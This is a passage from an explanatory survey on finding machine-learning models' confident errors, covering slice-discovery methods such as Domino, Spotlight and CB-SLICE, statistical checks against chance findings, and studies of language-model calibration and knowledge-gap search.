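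The ambiguous pairs are a problem for the assumption that an oracle can supply the true label. For one drawing, 92% of American raters said it showed a bird, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the first round, raters said whether a label applied to a picture, and in the second, whether a model had been right about it. The majority verdict differed between the rounds for 36% of the pairs that went through both, though almost all of these changes were to or from "ambiguous" rather than from "yes" to "no". A contest that rewards disagreement probably attracts ambiguous pictures, so its organisers have to remove many submissions before they can count errors.

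### Language models as searchers

Researchers have also begun to give parts of the search to language models. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, compared crowd workers with GPT-3.5, a model much weaker than current ones. They started from texts in which a small automatic change had caused a classifier to make a confident error. In one example, replacing "sad" with "dejected" made the classifier label an unhappy message "positive" with 94% confidence. The workers and GPT-3.5 each wrote hypotheses about the causes of such errors. They then used existing hypotheses to suggest other weaknesses the classifier might have, and wrote new texts to fit both kinds of hypothesis.

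The 168 workers cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 produced the same number of hypotheses and texts for $46. Adding GPT-3.5's texts to the training data reduced the number of confident errors by an average of 19.5%. Lippmann and colleagues report a 16.8% reduction for the workers' texts, but the six results in their paper average 18.5%, so the difference between the workers' texts and GPT-3.5's was small.

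The workers' results varied more. Their texts reduced confident errors by 56% in one test but increased them by 5% in another. A few workers had insights that GPT-3.5 lacked. When an automatic change turned "June 15" into "John 15", one worker realised that it now looked like a Bible reference. Some of the other workers' answers looked as if ChatGPT had written them, so the tests may not have cleanly compared people with a language model. The results also don't show whether the search for different weaknesses found any new blind spots, because half of the texts in every test came from that search and half from explanations of known errors.

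*GH-ESD* (2025) describes a way to start searching without any known errors. The method prompts a language model to list every reason why a vision model might fail at a given task, sorted by factors such as image quality and object attributes. It also instructs the language model to word the reasons so that a program can use them to retrieve or group matching images. The list may include reasons that a developer would have missed, but a reason can expose an error only if the collection contains an image that matches it.

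Programs can also generate test cases. *VLTest* (2026) describes a program that tests models that take both a picture and a text, such as those that decide whether a caption matches a photograph. The program alters the picture, the text or both, and looks for changes in the model's output. In some cases, the output went wrong only when both were altered, which makes these failures similar to the one with the white dog.

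A changed output is not always an error, because a question can have more than one acceptable answer. In *VLTest*, 86% to 92% of changed outputs were confirmed failures when only the picture had been altered, compared with 75% to 83% when both the picture and the text had been altered. These rates are not directly comparable with the 25% to 27% for Beat the Machine, because they cover only the altered inputs that changed the output, whereas the rates for Beat the Machine cover everything that players submitted.

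A fairer comparison would use the full cost of each confirmed confident error, including the cost of checking candidates that turn out not to be errors. The $46 spent on GPT-3.5 covered hypotheses and texts, but doesn't show how many of those texts the original classifier would have got wrong. The cost for Beat the Machine can be roughly estimated. About seven in every 100 submissions on hate speech were fully confident errors, so judges had to check about 15 pages to confirm one. At 30 seconds a page, that is seven or eight minutes of a judge's time, plus a 50-cent bonus and whatever the players earned for their other submissions.

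## Grouping errors when labels are available

Most of the effort in a guided search goes into getting true labels. Some developers already have them, for example in a test set or in records of how past cases turned out, but they still have to work out what the errors have in common. If a model mislabels 400 of 10,000 labelled photographs, the developers can list all 400 immediately, but they may not notice that 150 show white dogs.

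Grouping a model's errors using labeled data is called slice discovery. An error slice is a group of cases that share a meaningful trait, such as "white dogs", on which the model does markedly worse than elsewhere. The groups described earlier had to be formed before the oracle gave any labels, whereas slice discovery can use the labels to form them. It also usually includes errors at all confidence levels, so a developer who cares only about confident errors can remove the low-confidence predictions first.

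Slice discovery, like a search of a fixed pool, can't find a kind of error that is missing from the labelled cases. For example, if a test set's only dogs are black and its only cats are light, slice discovery can't show that the model mistakes white dogs for cats.

### Domino: embed, group, describe

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) presented *Domino*, an early method with three steps. The first step turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. For photographs, they used CLIP, a pretrained network that embeds pictures and phrases in the same space, so a picture of a dog lies near the words "a dog".

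The second step sorts the cases into groups with a mixture model, which gives each case a probability of belonging to each group. The probability is proportional to

size of group × fit of embedding × P(true label | group)^γ × P(predicted label | group)^γ

where γ sets how much the labels matter compared with the embedding. The method alternates between assigning cases to groups and recalculating what each group looks like.

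Suppose two groups are the same size, one mostly white dogs and the other mostly light cats. A new photograph shows a white dog, but its embedding fits the cat group three times as well. The true label is "dog" for 90% of the dog group and 10% of the cat group, while the model predicts "cat" for nearly everything in both. If γ is 0, the photograph has a 25% chance of belonging to the dog group. If γ is 1, the odds become 1 × 0.9 to 3 × 0.1, and the chance rises to 75%.

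The third step describes each group in words. The method takes the group's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding for its most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands. For a group of white dogs, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave mainly the colour.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings made from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In each, a real or simulated model did badly on a known slice of the data. Some slices were rare in training, some had unreliable training labels, and in others a correlation that the model could have relied on did not hold. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

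The white dogs would be a slice of the correlation type. On slices of this type in photographs, a very simple method did better than Domino's mixture model. It grouped the cases by true and predicted label and ignored what they looked like. This can work when one misleading correlation causes most of the errors, because nearly every dog the model classified as a cat is then a white dog.

### Spotlight: one bad region at a time

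Domino divides up all the cases. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search for a single region where the model does badly, using the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Each case gets a weight of

max(1 − τ × squared distance from the centre, 0)

and the method adjusts the centre and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The weights must add up to a minimum, such as 2% of the cases, or the spotlight could shrink to the single worst case. To find another region, the method reduces the losses it has already covered and starts again.

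For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln(probability given to the true label). If a cat-or-dog classifier mistakes a white dog for a cat, the loss is 0.8 at 55% confidence, 2.1 at 88% and 4.6 at 99%. Spotlight therefore gives more weight to confident errors, whereas Domino uses only the predicted label. But unlike Domino, Spotlight needs access to the network's internals.

On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English had consistently labelled negative. Almost all of the individual reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label, because the customer had written a complaint but given four or five stars. A developer who read only these most confident errors would have missed the problem with Spanish.

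Spotlight does not describe the regions it finds, so people have to look for the pattern in each one. With photographs of faces, they could recognise groups such as profile views and young children. Patterns in the reviews were harder to recognise, and d'Eon and colleagues had to compare word frequencies.

### Tracing errors to concepts

A phrase that fits a group of pictures may have little to do with why the model failed on them. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this by working with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "light coat" and "dog's face", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The method has three steps:

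1. For each misclassified case, it calculates how much the label probabilities would change if someone set a concept to "present" or "absent". It keeps the concepts with the largest average effect in each class.
2. It clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concepts.
3. It finds the concepts that most affect membership of each cluster and reports them as keywords, along with whether the model predicted them correctly.

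One model's task was to add two handwritten digits. The keywords for one cluster showed that the model had mistaken a 3 on the right for a 2, and so gave a sum of 5 instead of 6.

Some of the clusters that Konforti and colleagues found contradict their starting assumption that systematic errors must come from wrongly predicted concepts. In training, 90% of the pairs showing two 1s were red. When a pair was not red, the model recognised both digits but still got the sum wrong. The white dog could be an error of this kind, in which the model recognised the light coat and the dog's face but had not seen them together in training.

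The table compares methods by Precision@10. For each known slice, this is the share of the ten most typical members of the best-matching group that belong to the slice. *HiBug2* (2025) tags images with attributes and looks for combinations of tags with high error rates. All the methods were applied to the same concept bottleneck models.

| Collection | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
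| Birds on land or water | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Faces | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages here. The concepts in its training labels included the attributes that defined the slices, such as the background behind a bird. It also clustered only errors, while the other methods had to sort correct predictions as well. If half of a model's errors belonged to one slice, even ten errors picked at random would score about 0.5. CB-SLICE cannot be used on a black-box model, because it needs a special type of model and concept labels to train it.

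### Testing written hypotheses

*GH-ESD* deals with object detection, where a model has to find every bicycle or face in a picture. As described earlier, the method asks a language model why a detector might fail. It also generates descriptions of actual images and turns recurring details into further hypotheses. These hypotheses can express relations that separate tags cannot, such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person".

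A second model, which handles both pictures and text, then judges whether each object fits each hypothesis. The match score is

e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

where "yes" and "no" stand for the model's raw scores for those two answers. If the hypothesis is right, the detector should fail more often as the match gets stronger. To test this, the method sorts the objects with a match above 0.5, fits a straight line within a window that slides along the list, and records the steepest slope. It keeps the hypothesis if that slope is above 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" did not.

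Taking the steepest slope makes it easy for a hypothesis to pass by luck. If a window holds five objects with match scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector happens to fail on the last two, the slope is 30. However, a version that used rank correlation and corrected for the number of hypotheses did about as well, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the steepest-slope version.

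For the evaluation, three researchers examined the errors of five models on over 12,000 images and defined 42 slices, half for detecting objects and half for outlining them. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also produced far fewer slices, 102 compared with 3,666. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's slices to be related to a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may be biased towards their wording.

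### Asking which cases belong together

An annotator can also help define a slice, as in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. The true labels are already known, and the annotator says whether a given case belongs to the slice. A small classifier learns from these answers, and a query rule selects the next case for the annotator, up to a fixed budget.

The experiments used online comments from a collection for detecting toxic language. The slices came from existing annotations, either of the people a comment mentioned ("female", "Christian") or of how readers reacted ("disagree", "sad"). The language model Llama-3.1-8B turned each comment into numbers. The slice classifier received either the raw numbers from one of its layers or the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses such numbers as features of which only a few are active at a time. These are the best results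 for the "disagree" slice:

| Input | Slice classifier | Accuracy | Annotations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Raw numbers | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result came from a neural network that used only 2% of the available annotations but required careful tuning. With the simpler support vector machine, a few hundred annotations were enough for slices such as "female", whose comments share certain words, but the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000.

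Each accuracy is the highest that the method reached on the test data, so it overstates what a developer could expect. Accuracy also depends on the size of the slice. If 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always output "no" would be 80% accurate.

Asking about the most uncertain cases worked better than choosing at random or choosing a varied sample, even though uncertainty sampling is a poor way to find confident errors. The two tasks use uncertainty scores from different models. In a search for confident errors, the score comes from the audited model, which labels the white dog a cat with 88% confidence, so the dog is never sent to the oracle. Here the score comes from the new slice classifier. After training on a few white dogs and a few black ones, it might give a cream-coloured dog a 50% chance of belonging to the slice. An answer about that dog helps to establish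 where the slice ends, however confident the audited model was.

The slice classifier can also have blind spots. If its first examples were all white terriers, it might confidently exclude white poodles, and requesting labels only for doubtful cases would not correct the error.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

To measure how many blind spots a method misses, researchers need to know every blind spot in the model they test it on. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created such models by training them to detect whether generated pictures of simple shapes contained a square. They mislabeled every training picture that had a chosen combination of features, so each model learned to fail on exactly those pictures. They also planted blind spots in models trained on real photographs, although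 these models may have had others as well.

The first two columns below give the share of planted blind spots each method found. PlaneSpot, which comes from the same study as those two columns, compresses the network's internal description of each picture to two dimensions, adds the confidence score, and looks for clusters. The last column gives Precision@10 for rare slices from *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same methods on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark.

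| Method | Generated shapes | Photographs | Rare slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 0.29 |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 0.53 |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 0.18 |

PlaneSpot came first in its developers' tests but last in the other comparison, where Yu and colleagues' own new method came first with 0.61. Yu's method links each case to its nearest neighbours and selects a set of cases with high losses and many links between them. Results can conflict even on the same collection. On the bird pictures, Domino's Precision@10 was 1.00 in *GH-ESD* but between 0.53 and 0.72 in *CB-SLICE*. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the usual validation pictures, in which bird and background are unrelated, with pictures from the training data.

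All the methods did much worse on photographs than on shapes, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the criteria for counting a blind spot as found. The methods also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had several, often because they merged two into one group. Narrow blind spots such as "elephants with people" were harder to find than broad ones such as "zebras".

On the generated shapes, only 2% to 9% of the reported groups were false. This is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the models tested were right on 99% of the pictures outside their blind spots, which left few stray errors to form a false group. The benchmark in *GH-ESD* has a similar weakness because it replaces every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer.

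### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice is useful only if someone can describe what it contains and correctly conclude that the model fails on such cases. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs, without planting any errors. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where the model seemed to fail in each group, such as on "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of errors.

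The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the group | Photographs that fitted the student's description | Correct descriptions |
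|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 of 20 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 of 20 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 of 20 | 73% |

Both methods had a statistically significant advantage over random errors in the number of photographs that fitted the descriptions, but only Domino had one in the share of correct descriptions. The check may also have made the descriptions look slightly better than they were. The photographs apparently came from the same collection as the groups, so some of the errors that had suggested a description could also have counted in its favour.

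Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when most of the photographs in a group fitted them. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions for Domino and PlaneSpot were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods seek out errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that collects the other 10% produces a coherent group on which the model is always wrong, and a developer may conclude that the model can't handle zebras with people at all.

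The students also often disagreed with each other. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and all different for 30%.

These results cast doubt on evaluations based only on whether people like the groups. In *HiBug2*'s user study, participants chose the method they preferred for coherence, coverage and usefulness, but a participant can prefer a convincing description that is wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool for checking descriptions. Given a description, it tries to collect every matching case, including those the model got right.

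### False slices

Even a complete group can have a high error rate by chance, and a search through many groups is likely to find some that do. Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no properties. Combinations of one to three properties, each either present or absent, define 9,920 groups. If the model is wrong on 10% of cases at random and every group has 20 cases, a given group has about a 1.1% chance of containing at least six errors. A search would therefore find about 110 groups with at least three times the normal error rate, all due to chance.

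Testing on new data removes most of these groups. If the developer labels 20 new cases from each of the 110 groups, each group again has a 1.1% chance of reaching six errors, so only about one will do so. The new cases must not be used to choose the groups, because the chance errors that got a group chosen would then be counted again in the test.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) audited the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 using 115 questions about long documents, of which it got 59 wrong. An existing search method, SliceLine, reported groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, one of them defined by three properties. They then tested properties individually. In one analysis of 34 properties, questions dense in names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in the first part of the data. In the part held back for checking,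 the difference was 5 points.

A statistical correction would have led to the same warning. Considered alone, a difference of 36 points or more had a 0.8% probability of arising by chance, well below the usual 5% limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, ranks the probabilities for all L properties from smallest to largest and requires the probability at rank r to be at most q × r / L, where q is the tolerated share of false findings. With 34 properties and a q of 10%, the smallest probability would have to be below 0.3%.

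Repantis and colleagues also propose their own procedure, JANUS. It shuffles the properties among the questions to estimate how large a difference chance can produce, then checks the properties that exceed it on the held-back data. When they removed all real patterns from the document questions, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for the standard correction followed by the same check. JANUS confirmed none of the 41 properties in the main analysis of these questions. But it did not test SliceLine's combinations of properties, so those groups could still be real.

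Overlapping groups complicate the corrections, because "women", "rural women" and "rural women over 60" share many members. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter correction that remains valid however the groups overlap. It divides the data into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for groups, testing them and measuring the final result. It tests each group by comparing it with 1,000 random groups of the same size and balance of labels. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to calculate limits on a model's performance that hold for all groups at once, even if there are infinitely many. An auditor can use these limits to clear groups as well as flag them.

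All these safeguards use up labels. In simulations with as many cases and properties as the main analysis of the document questions, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 points in only 4% of runs. For JANUS to detect it in 80% of runs, the difference had to be about 46 points. An audit of this size that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the errors have no pattern.

Testing a single suspicion takes much less data. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of photographs overall. A developer who suspects it does worse on white dogs collects ten new pictures of them, and the model gets five wrong. If its error rate on white dogs were also 10%, the probability of five or more errors would be under 0.2%.

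## Confident errors in language models

A language model can be used as a classifier. If someone gives it a film review and tells it to reply "positive" or "negative", it returns one of two labels, so someone searching for confident errors can treat it like any other black-box model. Its errors can also resemble those of other classifiers. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. The larger models made few high-confidence errors, but some of these were on pairs of sentences that look alike even though one doesn't follow from the other.

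Most people, though, use language models to answer questions in free text, where there is no fixed list of answers and no confidence score unless the user asks for one or calculates one.

### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer are one measure of confidence, but companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so users can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. Researchers call this agreement or self-consistency. The easiest measure to get is stated confidence, where users ask the model for a percentage along with its answer.

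The measures can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers that a bridge opened in 1932. It gives this year in six out of ten attempts and assigns the year's tokens a probability of about 0.6, but it states 95% confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the answer is a confident error by stated confidence and a known unknown by the other two measures.

Even a single measure of a model's confidence can change with the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured each answer's token probability, varying only the text placed before it. The average probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change determined whether token probability or stated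 confidence was better calibrated.

How well a confidence measure works can also depend on the language. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. In English, the two measures did about equally well.

Some scores can't be probabilities because they add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have totaled 100%. The average totals ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when it presented them as the user's.

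### Training data that nobody can check

Developers rarely disclose the full training data of a language model, which may include much of the public web. An outsider therefore can't establish that a type of case is missing from it, whereas one could for the photographs of white dogs. Errors can also have causes other than missing data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

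Indirect evidence of a mismatch can come from comparing a language model with a model trained on the relevant data. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, did this with hospital records. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, which of 300 patients had acute kidney injury, and compared it with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on 8,000 other admissions. They gave the language model each patient's data in four kinds of prompt:

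| Added to the patient's data | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.0% | 86% |
| The features that most influenced XGBoost | 52.0% | 86% |
| Four solved examples | 68.3% | 94% |
| Both | 75.3% | 94% |

With nothing added, Qwen identified none of the patients with the injury. Its stated confidence depended on the format of the prompt and didn't indicate whether a prediction was right.

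XGBoost's predictions were correct for 82.3% of patients overall and for 99% of the 105 patients on whom it was most confident. For those 105, Qwen, given four examples, was correct only 65% of the time, although its stated confidence was 94%. These patients probably fit patterns that are clear in the hospital's records but that Qwen had not learned from general text. That would be a training-data mismatch, but Dasula and colleagues could not examine Qwen's training data to confirm it.

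They then trained another model to predict when Qwen would be right, mainly from how much its reasons differed from XGBoost's. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.08, but the method required patients whose true diagnosis was known.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a simple percentage. Larger models may not behave like this.

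### How often confident answers are wrong

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. Each question required linking several facts, and each model answered it three times. One condition used a folder containing only the relevant documents, and the other added many irrelevant ones.

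*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Students on a university course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models, and Ding later collected ten per question from three Claude models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked small open models questions about financial reports and counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with one another.

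| Model | Task | Counted as confident | Confident answers that were wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant documents only | Stated 90–100% | 17% of 123 | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Irrelevant documents added | Stated 90–100% | 19% of 118 | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | Stated 90–100% | 5% of 97 | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Irrelevant documents added | Stated 90–100% | 11% of 81 | Sánchez |
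| GPT-4.1 | Science questions | At least 80% agreement | 48% | Ding |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Science questions | At least 80% agreement | 36% | Ding |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Science questions | At least 80% agreement | 20% | Ding |
| Qwen3-8B | Financial reports | Full agreement | About 23% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Financial reports | Full agreement | About 14% | *Confidently Wrong* |

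GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for every answer when it had only the relevant documents, so a reviewer who checked only its low-confidence answers would have checked none. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. Sánchez's figures are probably somewhat too high for both models, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong.

In Ding's tests, the more consistent models were not more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, the most of the three Claude models, but its majority answer was right less often than Sonnet's (58% against 63%). These prompts asked for a direct answer. When students told the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step first, the share of its confident answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%, so models that reason at length may do better than the table shows.

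Other studies use different denominators. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports the share of all its legal cases in which a system answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This share was 6.7% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI.

Some models are much better calibrated. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and calculated the Brier score:

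Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident.

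A test can also make models look worse through its choice of questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. At launch, every model tested was right less than 10% of the time, with a gap of more than 80 points between confidence and accuracy. The most accurate model now listed is right on 55% of the questions, with a gap of 39 points. Like the web pages submitted to Beat the Machine, these questions show that confident errors exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

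### Forecasts and abstentions

A model can also be overconfident about its own abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. For the 87 that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). Part of the gap probably arises because a list of promising problems favours those whose chances the model has overestimated. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70.

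In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated how well they had done on coding tasks they had just finished. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, but the later Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than ten points.

Declining to answer is another way for a model to signal doubt. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, even the best models scored just above 0, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

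Artificial Analysis also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is about 12/21, or 57%. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, probably because it declined most questions.

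### Errors that repeat

Repeating a question often doesn't expose a confident error. Several students independently tested each of Ding's questions with their own prompts. For 28% of the questions, every student who tried GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) looked inside three open models and found that confident errors were not clearly more sensitive to small disturbances than confident correct answers. Kalita and Singh found similar results for image classifiers.

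When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions. Some of its apparent confidence was a preference for certain letters, and it chose "D" too rarely regardless of the option's content.

A second company's model is not an independent check on the first model's answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of their shared questions wrong, and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Ding estimates that chance and a shared preference for certain answer letters would produce a match only 38% of the time. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Sánchez also found that the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions, although regrading the answers reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.21.

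### Searching an encyclopedia on a budget

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so a search for its errors has no natural pool of cases. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used English Wikipedia, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. Their method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), works as follows:

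1. A program draws 40 paragraphs from across Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories.
2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rewordings of the same question, and takes the right answers from the paragraph.
3. The tested model answers them. If it gets more than half of the questions on a paragraph wrong, that paragraph becomes a "source error" and leaves the pool.
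4. For each source error, the program finds the 50 paragraphs with the most similar embeddings. To save time, it first compares the source with article summaries, then with paragraphs in the best-matching articles. It draws 40 of the paragraphs it has found for the next round.
5. The program records which source errors led to which later paragraphs. If the paragraphs that followed from a source have an average error rate below 50%, it stops using that source.
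6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

For example, if a model fails on a paragraph about a minor opera, the next round may include paragraphs about the composer and other operas of the period. If the model does well on those, the search moves on to other topics.

SEA has no bonus for unexplored areas, unlike the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. After the first round, it searches only near errors it has already found, so it can miss a weak area far from all of them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting paragraphs affect the results.

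### What the search found and what it cost

Song and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They compared SEA with two other automatic methods. Automated Capability Discovery has a language model generate tasks from its own knowledge, while AutoBencher retrieves pages related to a given topic to build a difficult test.

With the same budget, SEA found between 203 and 355 source errors per model, and Automated Capability Discovery found between 3 and 13 failed tasks. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% on SEA's questions and 30% on AutoBencher's. The reported cost per error was $0.006 for SEA, $0.054 for AutoBencher and about $3.60 for Automated Capability Discovery.

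The differences in cost reflect the search methods less than they appear to. SEA's error rate was only about a quarter higher than AutoBencher's, so most of the ninefold saving must come from cheaper questions. The figure of $0.006 per error also appears to include every wrong answer, even when several are answers to rewordings of one question. A search of GPT-4o with 20,000 questions cost about $41, including $33 for writing the questions. That is $0.006 for each of roughly 6,800 wrong answers, but about $0.17 for each of the 247 source errors, which are closer to the failed tasks that the other method counts.

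A comparison with random selection gives better evidence that the search itself works. On four of the models, the overall error rate rose steeply over 20 rounds and then levelled off with SEA, but hardly rose when the program chose paragraphs at random. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a later method that looks for questions about meeting transcripts that an AI assistant answers wrongly, found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing.

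SEA counts all errors and doesn't measure confidence. Its rewordings of each question could be used to measure confidence by how well a model's answers agree, and a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version would count as confident. Song and colleagues used the rewordings only to avoid mistaking errors caused by a question's wording for gaps in knowledge.

### What carries over from classifiers

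Like the classifier searches, SEA assumes that similar cases tend to fail together, and its advantage over random selection supports that assumption. Song and colleagues also found that each model's errors formed clusters, such as culture and the arts for GPT-4o. The clusters are weaker evidence, because a search that moves from each error to its neighbours will produce clusters anyway.

In a search for a classifier's errors, the main cost is a person's time to label each example. SEA also has a limited budget, but most of it pays for writing questions and running the model, because the paragraph supplies the answer. This works only where a trusted text contains the answer, so a new legal question would still need a lawyer.

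Language models have no fixed set of classes, so the searcher cannot concentrate on a critical class and has to choose subjects or kinds of question instead, and decide which wrong answers would do harm. It is also harder to say what counts as one error. Huang and colleagues search for recurring patterns of failure and treat single wrong answers only as evidence of those patterns, so that a search is not rewarded for finding the same mistake many times.

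Answers can also be partly right. In *AgentTime*, a program's score is the share of hidden tests it passes. On one project, two models estimated their scores at around 70%, but the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. Most people would call these confident errors, but an estimate of 90% for a program that scores 75% is harder to classify. Anyone searching for confident errors therefore needs a threshold for answer quality as well as one for confidence.

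### Judges that make mistakes

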